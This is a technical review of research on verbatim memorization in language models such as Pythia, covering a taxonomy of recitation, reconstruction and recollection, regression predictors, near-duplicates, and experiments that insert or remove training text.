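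The counts can grow late in training even if much of the learning happens early, because a passage counts only when all 32 tokens are right. If a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 52% of passages. At 99%, it would complete 72%. Small late improvements on passages that a model has mostly learned can therefore add many passages to the count.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, also found that memorization grew during training. They used a looser criterion, counting a passage as memorized if the model's output contained more than half of the pairs of neighboring tokens in the true continuation. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the memorization rate in their Pythia sample rose from 1.4% to 2.6%. These rates are puzzlingly low, since the paper describes the sample as sequences already known to be extractable.

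They also conclude that models first memorize text with low redundancy, meaning text in which few tokens are predictable from the others. However, their formula for redundancy cannot produce a value above 2, and the averages they report are above 4. Those averages would fit the plain entropy of a 32-token prompt, which is at most 5 bits and is lower for repetitive text. If they measured entropy instead, the models memorized repetitive text first, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

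A model's ability to reproduce rare text can also disappear and return during training. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) selected complex passages that Pythia 1B had been trained on only once and tested the model every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000. They measured how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's output into the true continuation. This distance rose and fell for individual passages, but the average had no clear trend, and passages became memorized about as often as they were forgotten. The model failed to reproduce some passages at step 10,000 but reproduced them by step 19,000, without training on another exact copy in between.

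This does not contradict the steady growth of recollection in the 12B model. Most of the passages Duan and colleagues followed were never memorized, so an average over all of them could easily hide an increase among the few that were. They also searched only for repeats with matching runs of at least 30 tokens. One of their examples is an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, and the model's outputs for it resemble other versions of the same message. Some of the apparent recoveries may therefore come from training on fuzzy duplicates.

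Training on a passage can leave a trace even when the passage is not extractable. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a model's predictions still reflect the order of its training text. Using 40,000 samples of 64 tokens, the test could still detect the order of text from before step 70,000 after Pythia had trained for 70,000 more steps (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). The signal was stronger in the 6.9B model than in smaller ones. Biderman and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a passage's position in training does not affect whether Pythia memorizes it. The two findings are compatible because a difference too small to change whether a passage passes the extraction test can still be clear across 40,000 samples.

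Forgetting is easier to see in other models. For *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted chosen passages into the training data 256 times each and then stopped. Memorization peaked when the insertions ended and then declined, and models trained on the passages early retained them less well than models trained on them late. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that memorization in OLMo 2 13B is strongly biased toward recently seen text. In Pythia's training data, by contrast, a common license notice recurs until the end, and recited text seems to need that repetition because training on other text keeps overwriting it.

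## Predicting which sequences a model will memorize

Even the 12B Pythia model memorized only about 1.3% of the passages in the extraction test. To find out how these passages differ from the rest, Prashanth and colleagues measured a range of properties for each passage and trained statistical models to predict from those properties whether Pythia had memorized it. They used the results to describe how the three kinds of memorization differ and to argue that the kinds are real divisions, not just convenient labels.

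### The properties they measured

Several of the properties describe how a passage relates to the rest of the training data. The most obvious is the number of exact copies of its continuation, which the sorting rules also use.

Semantic matches are passages with a similar meaning. To find them, the researchers turned every 64-token passage into a vector with SBERT, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and counted the passages whose vectors lay close to the one in question. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. (The paper gives the condition as a similarity of 0.8 or less, which would count the passages that are *not* alike. It presumably means 0.8 or more.)

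Textual matches are the semantic matches whose prompts also differ by only a few characters. They are meant to catch slight variations on boilerplate. Since the comparison uses characters, it also catches identical strings that are tokenized differently.

Token frequency is how often each token of the passage occurs in the Pile. The researchers summarized it by the mean, median, minimum, maximum and quartiles. A low minimum means the passage contains a rare token.

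Two other properties concern patterns within the passage itself: the result of the template test and the length of the passage in a Huffman code, a compression method that gives shorter strings of bits to more frequent symbols. For example, a Huffman code could store the eight symbols "a a a a b b c d" in 14 bits by using 0 for a, 10 for b, 110 for c and 111 for d. Eight different symbols would need 3 bits each, or 24 in all. The code length therefore reflects repetition that the strict template test misses. However, it ignores order, so "a b a b a b a b" and "a a b b b a a b" have the same code length, although only the first has an obvious continuation.

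The last property is perplexity, which the researchers calculated separately for the prompt, the continuation and the whole passage. Unlike the others, it depends on the model as well as the text.

The perplexity of the continuation is very close to the thing it is supposed to predict. If a passage fails the extraction test, then at some position the correct token was not the model's first choice. Its probability there was at most 1/2, because the token ranked above it was at least as probable. Even if the other 31 tokens all had a probability of 1, the perplexity of the continuation, given the prompt, would be

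(1/2)^(−1/32) ≈ 1.022

Any continuation with a lower perplexity than this must pass the test. Above it, a passage can pass or fail.

These models are useful for showing which properties go together with memorization. They do not forecast memorization as Biderman and colleagues tried to, because they need the finished language model, and anyone who has that can run the extraction test instead.

### One regression or three

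All the predictive models are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the properties into a probability:

P(memorized) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are the properties of the passage, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant, the bias. The sum in the inner parentheses is the logarithm of the odds of memorization. Raising a property with a weight of 0.7 by one unit roughly doubles those odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. Prashanth and colleagues rescaled the continuous properties to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one unit of these is one standard deviation.

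Training the regression chooses the weights that best fit passages already known to be memorized or unmemorized. The researchers added a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2 regularization), which keeps the weights small and spreads them over properties that carry the same information. They also balanced the classes, so that the memorized passages counted for as much in total as the far more numerous unmemorized ones. Otherwise, a regression could do well by almost always predicting "not memorized".

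They compared three ways of using such regressions. The baseline was a single regression for all text. For the taxonomy, they grouped the passages by the kind of memorization they were candidates for and trained a separate regression on each group, so each property had three weights instead of one.

Three regressions have three times as many parameters as one and might fit better for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also trained sets of three regressions on other partitions of the text and searched for the best partition, using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each property as possible boundaries. The best partition divided the passages by Huffman code length and then by number of copies.

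This was a sensible control, but calling the partition "optimal" overstates the result. EleutherAI's instructions for its code describe the search as greedy, which normally means that it fixes the best first division before looking for the second, and so can miss a better pair. The search also could not use the boundary of five copies unless that boundary fell on a quartile. However, the researchers chose the winning partition by its score on the test passages, which should have given it an advantage in the final comparison.

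The search result gives the taxonomy some support. Code length roughly measures internal repetition, so the search found approximately the same two considerations, patterns and duplication, that Prashanth and colleagues had chosen by intuition.

### How well the predictions worked

The searched partition did slightly better than the single regression on most measures. Prashanth and colleagues found that their taxonomy was more accurate and better calibrated than either, except on recollection candidates, where it had low precision. They don't say in the text how much better it was.

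These measures can differ greatly when the event being predicted is rare. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 of 100,000 passages, or 1%. A regression flags 900 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. Of the 5,850 flagged passages, only 900 are memorized, so its precision is about 15%. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is nearly 95%, which is lower than the 99% a program would score if it never flagged anything.

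A regression is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the model memorizes passages. For example, the model has memorized about 30% of the passages that such a regression gives a 30% chance of being memorized.

The balanced classes may explain the low precision on recollection. A balanced regression treats memorized and unmemorized passages as equally common. If it flags everything above 50%, it flags every passage whose properties make memorization more likely than average for its group. For recollection candidates, that average is only a little above 0.17%, the share of all sequences in the deduplicated data that the 12B model recollected. It is higher because some sequences are candidates for other kinds of memorization. If it is 0.2%, the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the example above would give a precision of only about 3.5%. The single regression uses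 one average for all text, 1.3%, so it probably flags far fewer rare passages.

Balancing also affects calibration. If the true rate is 1.3%, a passage that a balanced regression gives a 90% chance of being memorized really has a chance of about 10%. The paper describes no correction for this, so "better calibrated" should be read as a comparison between the three approaches, not as a sign that the probabilities are right.

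Low precision matters most to someone looking for private information. The passages that the regression flags as recollection would mostly be text the model has not memorized, though the flags could still narrow down which passages to test.

### What matters for each kind

A predictable continuation is strongly associated with memorization for all three kinds. Part of this is unavoidable, for the arithmetical reason given above.

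Perplexity seems to predict memorization less well as models grow. Eichin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify memorized passages from the model's cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. They used 128 passages, half of them memorized. With measurements from step 10,000 of training, the classifier was right for 84.4% of passages with Pythia 1B and 77.3% with Pythia 6.9B. Adding measurements of the model's gradients raised both figures. The larger model also predicts unmemorized text better, so memorized and unmemorized passages are harder to tell apart. These accuracies are not comparable with results on ordinary training text, where memorized passages are rare.

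The more copies a recollection candidate has, the more likely the model is to memorize it, but the number of copies hardly matters for recitation candidates. Prashanth and colleagues conclude that exposure beyond five copies hardly increases memorization.

That conclusion is surprising because Carlini and colleagues had found that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, without leveling off at such a low number. The two results may be compatible. If doubling the copies always has the same effect, going from 2 copies to 4 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. But in a logistic regression on the raw count, every additional copy has the same effect. Recitation candidates range from six copies to many thousands, so the effect of one more copy, averaged over that range, would be tiny. A regression on the logarithm of the count might well show that duplication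 continues to matter.

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang and colleagues found that among the passages they counted as memorized by Pythia 12B, the average overlap between the output and the true continuation rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions went from 0 to 60. This is weak evidence that extra copies make little difference, because they had already divided the passages by that same overlap. A group selected for high scores has little room to improve, so we can learn little from the small rise about how a passage gets into the group.

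A recollection candidate is more likely to be memorized if it contains no rare tokens. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are harder for the model to memorize because it starts by giving them a low probability. This explanation is consistent with the extraction test, which a sequence fails if the model gets even one of 32 tokens wrong.

*Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize, offers later support. The experiment compared sequences of common and rare tokens, matched for length, by their negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model finds a text more probable. When the pressure was raised from its lowest setting, the score fell from 32.40 to 27.21 for common sequences and from 36.76 to 29.69 for rare ones. The rare sequences remained less probable, but they improved by about 7 points and the common ones by about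 5. This contradicts the paper's statement that frequent sequences benefit more from the extra pressure. Models generally find rare tokens hard to predict, so a comparison with text outside the training data would be needed to show how much of the difference is due to memorization.

Rare tokens can have the opposite effect under a different definition of memorization. Prashanth and colleagues cite research on machine translation by Dankers and colleagues, who found that rare tokens go together with *more* counterfactual memorization. They say their own results confirm the importance of rare tokens for recollection, but don't mention that the direction is reversed. A plausible reason for the difference is that rare tokens are hard to guess without training on the text, which raises counterfactual memorization, while common tokens make an exact completion easier. A model might therefore be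 less likely to output a phone number with unusual digits, but if it did, the output might be better evidence of memorization.

Prashanth and colleagues rejected the idea that recollected passages are common strings in an unusual tokenization, which would make the exact count miss most of their copies. If this explained recollection, candidates with many textual matches should be memorized more often, but the relationship was neutral or negative.

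This is reasonable evidence that different tokenizations aren't the main cause, but weaker evidence against near-copies in general. Textual matches are based only on the prompts. A boilerplate opening that continues differently in each document will have many matches, and they will make the right continuation harder to choose. A Bible verse with different numbering will also have many matches, but its continuation will be nearly the same every time. The measure doesn't distinguish these cases, so the harm from matches in the first could hide their benefit in the second.

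**Patterns.** Reconstruction candidates all follow a template by definition, so the template test cannot separate the memorized ones from the rest, but their compressibility can still vary. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a more recent family of open models, provides evidence that repetitive text is easier to reproduce, though it measures repetition by dividing the number of distinct tokens by the total number. For 500-token continuations, this ratio had a correlation of −0.54 with the overlap between output and original in one group of inserted texts and −0.45 in another. Overlap was especially high where the ratio was 0.4 or less. The report attributes many of those cases to template learning, not to memorization of unique content. Template learning is close to what Prashanth and colleagues mean by reconstruction.

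### Do predictable prompts help or hinder?

Prashanth and colleagues contradict themselves about the perplexity of the prompt. They say in the introduction that low-perplexity prompts enable recitation, but in the section on regression weights they say that unpredictable prompts are strongly associated with every kind of memorization except reconstruction.

They explain the second finding by the number of continuations a prompt can have. An unusual prompt often occurs before only one continuation, so it uniquely identifies that continuation. A predictable prompt may begin a common template, which helps the model reconstruct the rest. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they claim the opposite about recitation in the introduction.

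Both statements could be true if they describe different comparisons. A simple comparison shows whether memorized passages tend to have predictable prompts. A regression weight describes how memorization varies with the prompt's predictability when all the other properties stay the same. Memorized passages might usually be predictable from beginning to end, while among passages with equally predictable continuations, those with surprising prompts were memorized more often.

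The other evidence mostly supports the introduction on the simple comparison between perplexity and memorization. Prashanth and colleagues report that low-perplexity sequences are far more likely to be memorized. They also found a strong association in dependency tests, which examine the properties without relying on regression weights, though it was not equally strong for all memorized examples. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, overlap with the true continuation fell sharply as perplexity rose. Zhang and colleagues also read the earlier paper as linking memorization to low prompt perplexity.

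The regression weight may not even show a real effect of the prompt. The list of properties includes the perplexity of the whole passage, which is almost completely determined by the other two perplexities. If the prompt and the continuation have 32 tokens each, then

ln(whole) = ½ × ln(prompt) + ½ × ln(continuation)

Suppose that the prompt has no effect at all, and that the log-odds of memorization are simply −2 × ln(continuation) plus a constant. The same predictions also follow from

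−4 × ln(whole) + 2 × ln(prompt)

In this version the prompt has a weight of +2, as if a surprising prompt made memorization more likely. The penalty on large weights does not remove the problem. The combination with the smallest sum of squares that gives the same predictions has weights of −5/3 for the continuation, −2/3 for the whole passage and +1/3 for the prompt. The penalty would therefore still favor a positive weight for the prompt, even though how surprising the prompt is has no effect on memorization in this example.

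The real regressions are messier than this, because the researchers rescaled the properties and may have used perplexities without taking logarithms. The overlap between the three measures also doesn't explain why reconstruction should differ from the other kinds of memorization, but it does make the weights poor evidence that unusual prompts work as an index. Refitting the regressions without the perplexity of the whole passage would be an easy check. Until someone does, it seems safest to say that memorized passages tend to have low perplexity, and that the separate effect of the prompt is unknown.

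### Other limits of the weights

Prashanth and colleagues warn about another kind of misleading weight. If a property has the same value for every passage in a group, it can act as part of the regression's bias. For example, if x is always 1, a bias of −2 and a weight of 0 give the same predictions as a bias of −3 and a weight of 1. The weight of 1 looks like an effect of x, even though x doesn't vary within the group. The risk is greater after sorting because the sorting rules make some properties constant. For example, no recollection candidate passes the template test.

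They also acknowledge that their regressions capture only linear relationships. In each regression, a given increase in a property changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the property's starting value. The actual relationships can curve or even change direction. In *Beyond Frequency*, the overlap scores of unmemorized passages fell from 0.15 to 0.05 as token frequency rose, then climbed to 0.4. A straight line fitted to these scores would show a modest increase and miss the initial decline.

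For these reasons, Prashanth and colleagues recommend reading the weights alongside their dependency tests, which are more general.

### Does this make the kinds natural?

In philosophy, a natural kind is a category that corresponds to a division in the world and not only to human convenience. Gold is a common example. "Objects that weigh more than a kilogram" is not a natural kind, even if a postal service finds the category useful.

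Prashanth and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a taxonomy reflects natural kinds. They argue that it does if the relationships between properties differ from one category to another. Their clearest example is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

In an invented example, 2,000 passages are split into two groups, and some have a certain feature, such as a number in the prompt.

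| | Memorized without the feature | Memorized with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Group B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All passages | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |

Within each group, passages with the feature are 10 percentage points more likely to be memorized. Overall, they are 46 points less likely, because most of them belong to group B, where memorization is rare. A single regression that ignored the groups would give the feature a negative weight.

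The reversal is a good reason to separate the groups before drawing conclusions about the feature, but it doesn't show that the groups are natural kinds. Any division related to both the feature and memorization can produce the same reversal. Group A could consist of passages with more than five copies, passages with more than eight, or passages from websites that the Pile includes many times.

Prashanth and colleagues accept large changes in the strength of a relationship as well as complete reversals, and they report significant differences between the kinds, including differences in sign. But with so much data, even very small differences can be statistically significant. If a property had a correlation of 0.10 with memorization among a million passages of one kind and 0.11 among a million of another, the difference would be highly significant, at about seven times its standard error,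 but would hardly matter.

The test is also partly circular. Prashanth and colleagues had set the boundary for recitation where the relationships between the properties seemed to change, so they were likely to find different relationships on either side of it.

Even a single process with no boundary could produce different weights. Suppose the odds of memorization are always proportional to the number of copies. One more copy then doubles the odds for a passage that has one, but raises them by only 1% for a passage that has 100. Separate regressions on the raw count would give duplication a large weight for rare passages and a weight near zero for highly duplicated ones. Prashanth and colleagues found this pattern and interpret it as a difference between recollection and recitation. Three regressions could also predict better than one, because several straight lines can follow a curve more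 closely than one can.

Prashanth and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they credit the taxonomy's success to a "nonlinear thresholded relationship" between memorization and the properties that define the kinds. A better test of whether the kinds are natural would compare the taxonomy with one flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, that can represent curves and interactions between properties. If that model predicted memorization equally well without the three labels, the labels would probably be a convenient approximation to a smooth relationship. The search for an alternative partition cannot show whether they are, because it only compares one set of sharp boundaries with others.

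There is a stronger case for treating reconstruction as a distinct kind of memorization than for separating recitation from recollection. A model that can count can use that ability to complete a numbered list but not a legal notice, wherever the researchers draw the boundaries between categories. Recitation and recollection differ only in the number of copies, and five is not an obvious place to divide them. Prediction alone can't show whether the model stores and retrieves the two kinds differently, because a regression on the text and its perplexity contains no information about which parts of the model produced the output.

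## Testing whether rarely seen text is really memorized

A model that reproduces a passage with only two or three exact copies in its training data may have learned it from those copies or from similar text not included in the count. Prashanth and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they studied already trained models, whose training data they could not control. An experiment can distinguish between the explanations by adding new text to the training data a known number of times.

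### Inserting new text into Pythia's training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint. The control model trained on the next part of the original training data. The treatment model trained on the same data in the same order, except that new sequences replaced some of the original ones. Differences between the two models should come from the new text. This method approximates counterfactual memorization with little compute.

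The inserted text came from 100 documents published after the Pile's cutoff at the end of 2020. They included Wikipedia articles, BBC reports, academic papers and code in three recent programming languages. Huang and colleagues took 256 tokens from each document and checked that no sequence shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also shuffled the tokens of each sequence to make a second version with little structure for a model to predict.

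To measure memorization, the researchers prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from an inserted sequence and had it generate 64 more. The score is the longest run of correct tokens at the start of any continuation. They left out prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the correct continuation, because the model could have copied them. This test is more lenient than the usual extraction test, which gives the model only one prompt.

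The single-exposure test started from the step-80,000 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and trained them for 200 steps. A new sequence appeared in the first batch, the group of sequences processed before the first parameter update. The score peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the training algorithm carries part of each update over into later ones. Even at the peak, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens on average, and about 5 for shuffled sequences.

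Smaller batches gave longer matches because each sequence had more influence on the update. The original training used much larger batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. The inserted sequence, cut to 224 tokens for this test, made up 1/128 of an experimental batch but would have been about 1/9,400 of an original one. The updates were also about twice as large as at the same point in the original training. Both differences should have made memorization easier, yet the matches fell well short of 32 tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that models up to about this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after one exposure.

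The single-exposure test shows that models don't normally memorize an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once, but it used 16 sequences, too few to rule out that this happens to one passage in several hundred. The 12B Pythia model recollected only about 0.17% of its training sequences. If one exposure were enough for 0.17% of sequences, a sample of 16 would include such a sequence less than 3% of the time. Recollection also allows up to five exact copies in the training data, so a recollected passage need not have been memorized from a single exposure.

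Huang and colleagues also inserted sequences repeatedly, 40 times for Pythia 160M and 20 times for Pythia 2.8B, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches, and the larger model memorized more than the smaller one even with half as many exposures. Shuffled sequences were harder to memorize than the originals in all but one case. If models retrieved stored text mainly by its unusual tokens, the shuffled sequences might have been easier to memorize. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because shuffling also makes the continuation harder to predict.

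A model that predicts text well has less to memorize. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 tokens from sequences that a 160M treatment model had memorized. The control model, which had not trained on those sequences, still predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. Their interventions on the models' internal states also suggest that producing memorized text relies on general language ability.

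### Four kinds of text that only look rare

Huang and colleagues also examined text that Pythia 6.9B had memorized in its original training. They tested a million sequences of 128 tokens and found about 9,000 that contained a memorized passage. They took a string of 16 memorized tokens from each of 2,500 of these sequences and counted how often it occurred in a sample of 10 million training sequences. In 94% of cases, the string occurred at least once per five million sequences. They labeled the other 6%, or about 150 passages, by hand and found four patterns.

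| Pattern | Share | Description | Likely kind if the passage has five or fewer exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard wording, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt | Recollection |
| Variation | 21% | Known text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | Recollection |
| Induction | 17% | Repeating text or ordered numbers | Reconstruction, if it passes the template test |
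| Composition | 8% | Familiar phrases combined according to a rule that the prompt makes clear | Recollection |

One template is a piece of Java code. The prompt contains the name `ExternalMembershipManager`, and the model writes a function that returns the object of that name, followed by the start of a function that sets it. Programmers routinely write such pairs with other names. Prashanth and colleagues use "template" differently in their taxonomy. They test for repetition or counting within a single passage. The Java code has neither, so it would count as recollection in their taxonomy.

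The variations include a verse from Psalm 91 about treading "upon the lion and adder", and the rule of evidence on expert testimony, formatted with unusual line breaks. They resemble the Bible verse and the Supreme Court quotation that Prashanth and colleagues classified as recollection.

An example of induction is a table in which each number is one higher than the number above it. This should count as reconstruction, but the template test as written would reject it because the published excerpt begins with "01", the end of the number 3601. An example of composition is a list of liver enzymes by abbreviation and full name. Once the prompt includes "AST: aspartate aminotransferase", the model can continue in the same form with ALT and its full name, which it would know from other medical texts.

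If all these passages had five or fewer exact copies, at least 80% of them would probably count as recollection. But the deduplicated Pile has about 98 million sequences, so once per five million sequences means about 20 occurrences, and some of the passages may have enough copies to count as recitation. The published examples, however, occur only once or twice.

The length of the counted string also affects how many copies are found. Prashanth and colleagues counted copies of 32-token strings and found that 15.7% of the passages memorized by the 6.9B model had five or fewer. In another sample, counted with 16-token strings, only 6% occurred fewer than about 20 times. The samples differ in other ways, but string length probably explains much of the gap, because a shorter string also matches versions of a text that differ elsewhere in the passage.

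None of the four labels describes real memory of a rare text. Huang and colleagues argue that the apparently rare passages either have copies that the count missed or are not memorized at all, since a checkpoint from before the model trained on the passage can already write it. The earlier checkpoint's output is stronger evidence than the labels. However, they describe that output for their examples as the sequence "or a close variant", and a close variant fails the extraction test. Where the earlier checkpoint wrote only a close variant, the model may have learned the last few details from the rare version itself, as Prashanth and colleagues suggested, which would be real memorization after few exposures, but of only a few tokens.

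### How much a near-copy counts

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much models learn from fuzzy duplicates. The paper uses the term "mosaic memory" for a model's ability to memorize a sequence by combining pieces of several similar ones.

The researchers had a language model write artificial sequences of 100 tokens each, and tossed a coin for each sequence to decide whether to include it in the training data. They added each included sequence along with a set of fuzzy duplicates. In the main experiment, they made these duplicates by replacing tokens at random positions, chosen separately for each duplicate. They then continued training an existing model on this data.

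Afterwards they tried to tell from the model's token probabilities which sequences it had trained on, which is called a membership inference attack. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training sequence above a random one left out of training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Finally, Shilov and colleagues repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to find the number that gave the same AUC. If one original and nine fuzzy duplicates have the same effect as seven exact copies, then the nine fuzzy duplicates are equivalent to six exact ones, and each counts as 6/9, or about 0.67, of an exact duplicate. They call this value ρ, the exact duplicate equivalent.

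With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, so two such duplicates are worth more than one exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, ρ was still between 0.13 and 0.19.

The paper's headline result is that a fuzzy duplicate can count for up to 0.8 of an exact one. Inserting one random token between 20-token pieces of the sequence gave a ρ of 0.83 in GPT-Neo. But scattering the same pieces separately through the training data gave 0.48, so more than half of that effect does not depend on the model connecting the pieces.

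Similar wording mattered much more than similar meaning. Paraphrases by three language models had a ρ between 0.13 and 0.34, and those that shared the most wording with the original had the highest value. Duplicates with 15 tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning, reached 0.43. The count of semantic matches that Prashanth and colleagues used is therefore a poor measure of relevant near-copies.

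These results are a problem for a threshold based on exact copies. A passage with three exact copies and 20 fuzzy duplicates, each worth 0.6 of an exact copy, would have the equivalent of 15 copies, but the taxonomy would class it as a candidate for recollection. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) searched the Pile for such cases in *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier version of the work. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences had at least one fuzzy duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many fuzzy duplicates as exact ones.

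Shilov and colleagues also looked at sequences with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a larger and more recent dataset. Besides the exact copies, these sequences had an average of about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Some near-copies came from a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which use almost the same text with a different name. But the researchers chose frequently repeated sequences, so the figure doesn't show how many near-copies a passage with only two exact copies would have.

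Membership inference is also much easier than extraction, because an attack can detect that a model assigns a sequence a slightly higher probability than expected, even if the model would never generate it. Shilov and colleagues also tested approximate extraction and found that fuzzy duplicates contributed to it similarly.

Their replacements also fell at random positions, whereas real near-copies may all differ from a passage at the same position. If every duplicate has 10 of its 100 tokens replaced at random, about 90% of the duplicates still have the right token at any given position, and the model can learn the original from the majority. But if a Bible verse has an unusual wording in one rare translation, the model learns the wrong words there from the other translations. It must then get the unusual wording from the prompt or from the rare translation.

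### Completing passages after their removal

Another way to test whether a model must see a passage in training to complete it is to remove the passage and retrain. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with the GPT-2 design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They found the documents for which the model, given the first 25 tokens, could produce the next 25. They then removed every occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

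The new models still completed up to about 40% of the removed sequences. Liu and colleagues picked a few of these at random and found near-copies of every one. They then used a stricter filter, which removed any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The share of completed sequences fell to about 1%. The completed sequences had included famous quotations under the looser filter, but under the stricter one they were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

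The two filters roughly separate near-copies from reconstruction. The new model could complete the sequences that the looser filter missed, although no exact copies of them were left in the training data. Finding two exact copies of a passage is therefore poor evidence that the model learned it from those two copies. But the exact copies did matter for most memorized text, since the new models no longer completed at least 60% of the removed sequences, even though the looser filter left their near-copies in place.

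Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with the looser filter on a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model completed 74.4% of 1,000 removed sequences. These sequences may have been unusually common. The experiment changed 1.1 billion tokens of training data, about 1.1 million per sequence. Even if each removal replaced a few thousand tokens of surrounding text, each sequence would have had hundreds of copies on average, and text that common probably also has many near-copies.

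Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to reproduce a text exactly from near-copies alone. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 versions of each, replacing a different set of tokens with random ones in each version. After further training on versions with about half of the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts exactly. This answers part of the objection that Shilov and colleagues measured mainly membership. However, exact completion took far more near-copies than most rare passages are likely to have, and the replaced tokens were again at random positions.

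### What happens with one, four or sixteen copies

Several more recent experiments inserted text a fixed number of times during a full training run. The largest *Hubble* model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. A simple membership attack on this model, using passages from little-read books, had an AUC of 0.54 for passages inserted once, 0.56 for four copies, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64. The best attack reached 0.62 for four copies but hardly beat the simple attack for one.

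This agrees with the single-exposure result of Huang and colleagues. After one copy of a text, or even four, a model has usually memorized it only faintly. But *Hubble* also found that models began to memorize questions from some test sets after a single copy. These results are compatible because, to answer most of these questions correctly, a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few wrong ones, which can take a much smaller change in probabilities than extraction does. On the book passages, too, *Hubble* detected memorization with fewer copies when it used the model's probabilities than when it used a measure based on extraction.

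Repetition also increased the effect of test-set contamination in Bordt and Pawelczyk's model. Test questions inserted four times raised its accuracy by about one percentage point, and those inserted 144 times raised it by 19 points. In a separate experiment, they added an unusual token to the end of each dialogue. Rare tokens made the dialogues easier to detect than random tokens did, and increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. A string of unusual characters can therefore be hard to extract from a model even when it is easy to detect, since rare tokens make recollection candidates less likely to pass the extraction test.

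The *Hubble* experiments also show that the effect of a given number of copies depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. The same number of copies led to less memorization when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the 1-billion-parameter ones. Even if five copies were a natural boundary for Pythia 12B, there would be no reason to expect the same boundary for a model of another size or with more training data.

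### The case for memory after one exposure

Duan and colleagues followed complex passages through the training of Pythia 1B and, unlike Huang and colleagues, argue that a model can retain a passage after a single encounter. They call passages that disappear from the model's output and later return "latent" memories.

To test whether rarely seen text is really memorized, researchers selected passages for which the model's output at training step 10,000 was more than 50 edits away from the true 64-token continuation, but came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 altered copies of the step-10,000 model, each with a small amount of random noise added to all its parameters, and kept the output closest to the true continuation of each passage. These outputs often came close to the true continuation. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness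 did not reliably recover the passages.

The noise did not recover passages that the model had failed to memorize or had not yet trained on. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent memories were already in the parameters. The memories probably were there, but they may not have come from a single encounter. The researchers selected the latent memories, but not the other passages, because the model later came close to reproducing them. A disclaimer that many websites use in slightly different versions could therefore be counted as a latent memory whether or not the model had trained on that particular copy. A fairer comparison would use passages that the model had not trained on but still came close to reproducing at a later checkpoint.

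One of the published examples is a blog disclaimer. The model largely reproduces a sentence about checking product claims with the manufacturer, which sounds like standard wording. It then makes mistakes in the part about the blog itself, and at one checkpoint adds that the site is not affiliated with the Coca-Cola Company. Huang and colleagues would probably label this example a template or a variation, and the search for 30-token repeats could easily have missed other versions of the disclaimer.

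The disagreement is only partly about definitions. Duan and colleagues allow several wrong tokens, but a 64-token continuation within 10 edits of the original still reproduces far more text than the 12 tokens that Huang and colleagues' model reproduced after one exposure. Both could be right if one-shot memorization happens but is very rare. Given the examples, near-copies seem more likely to explain most of the latent memories.

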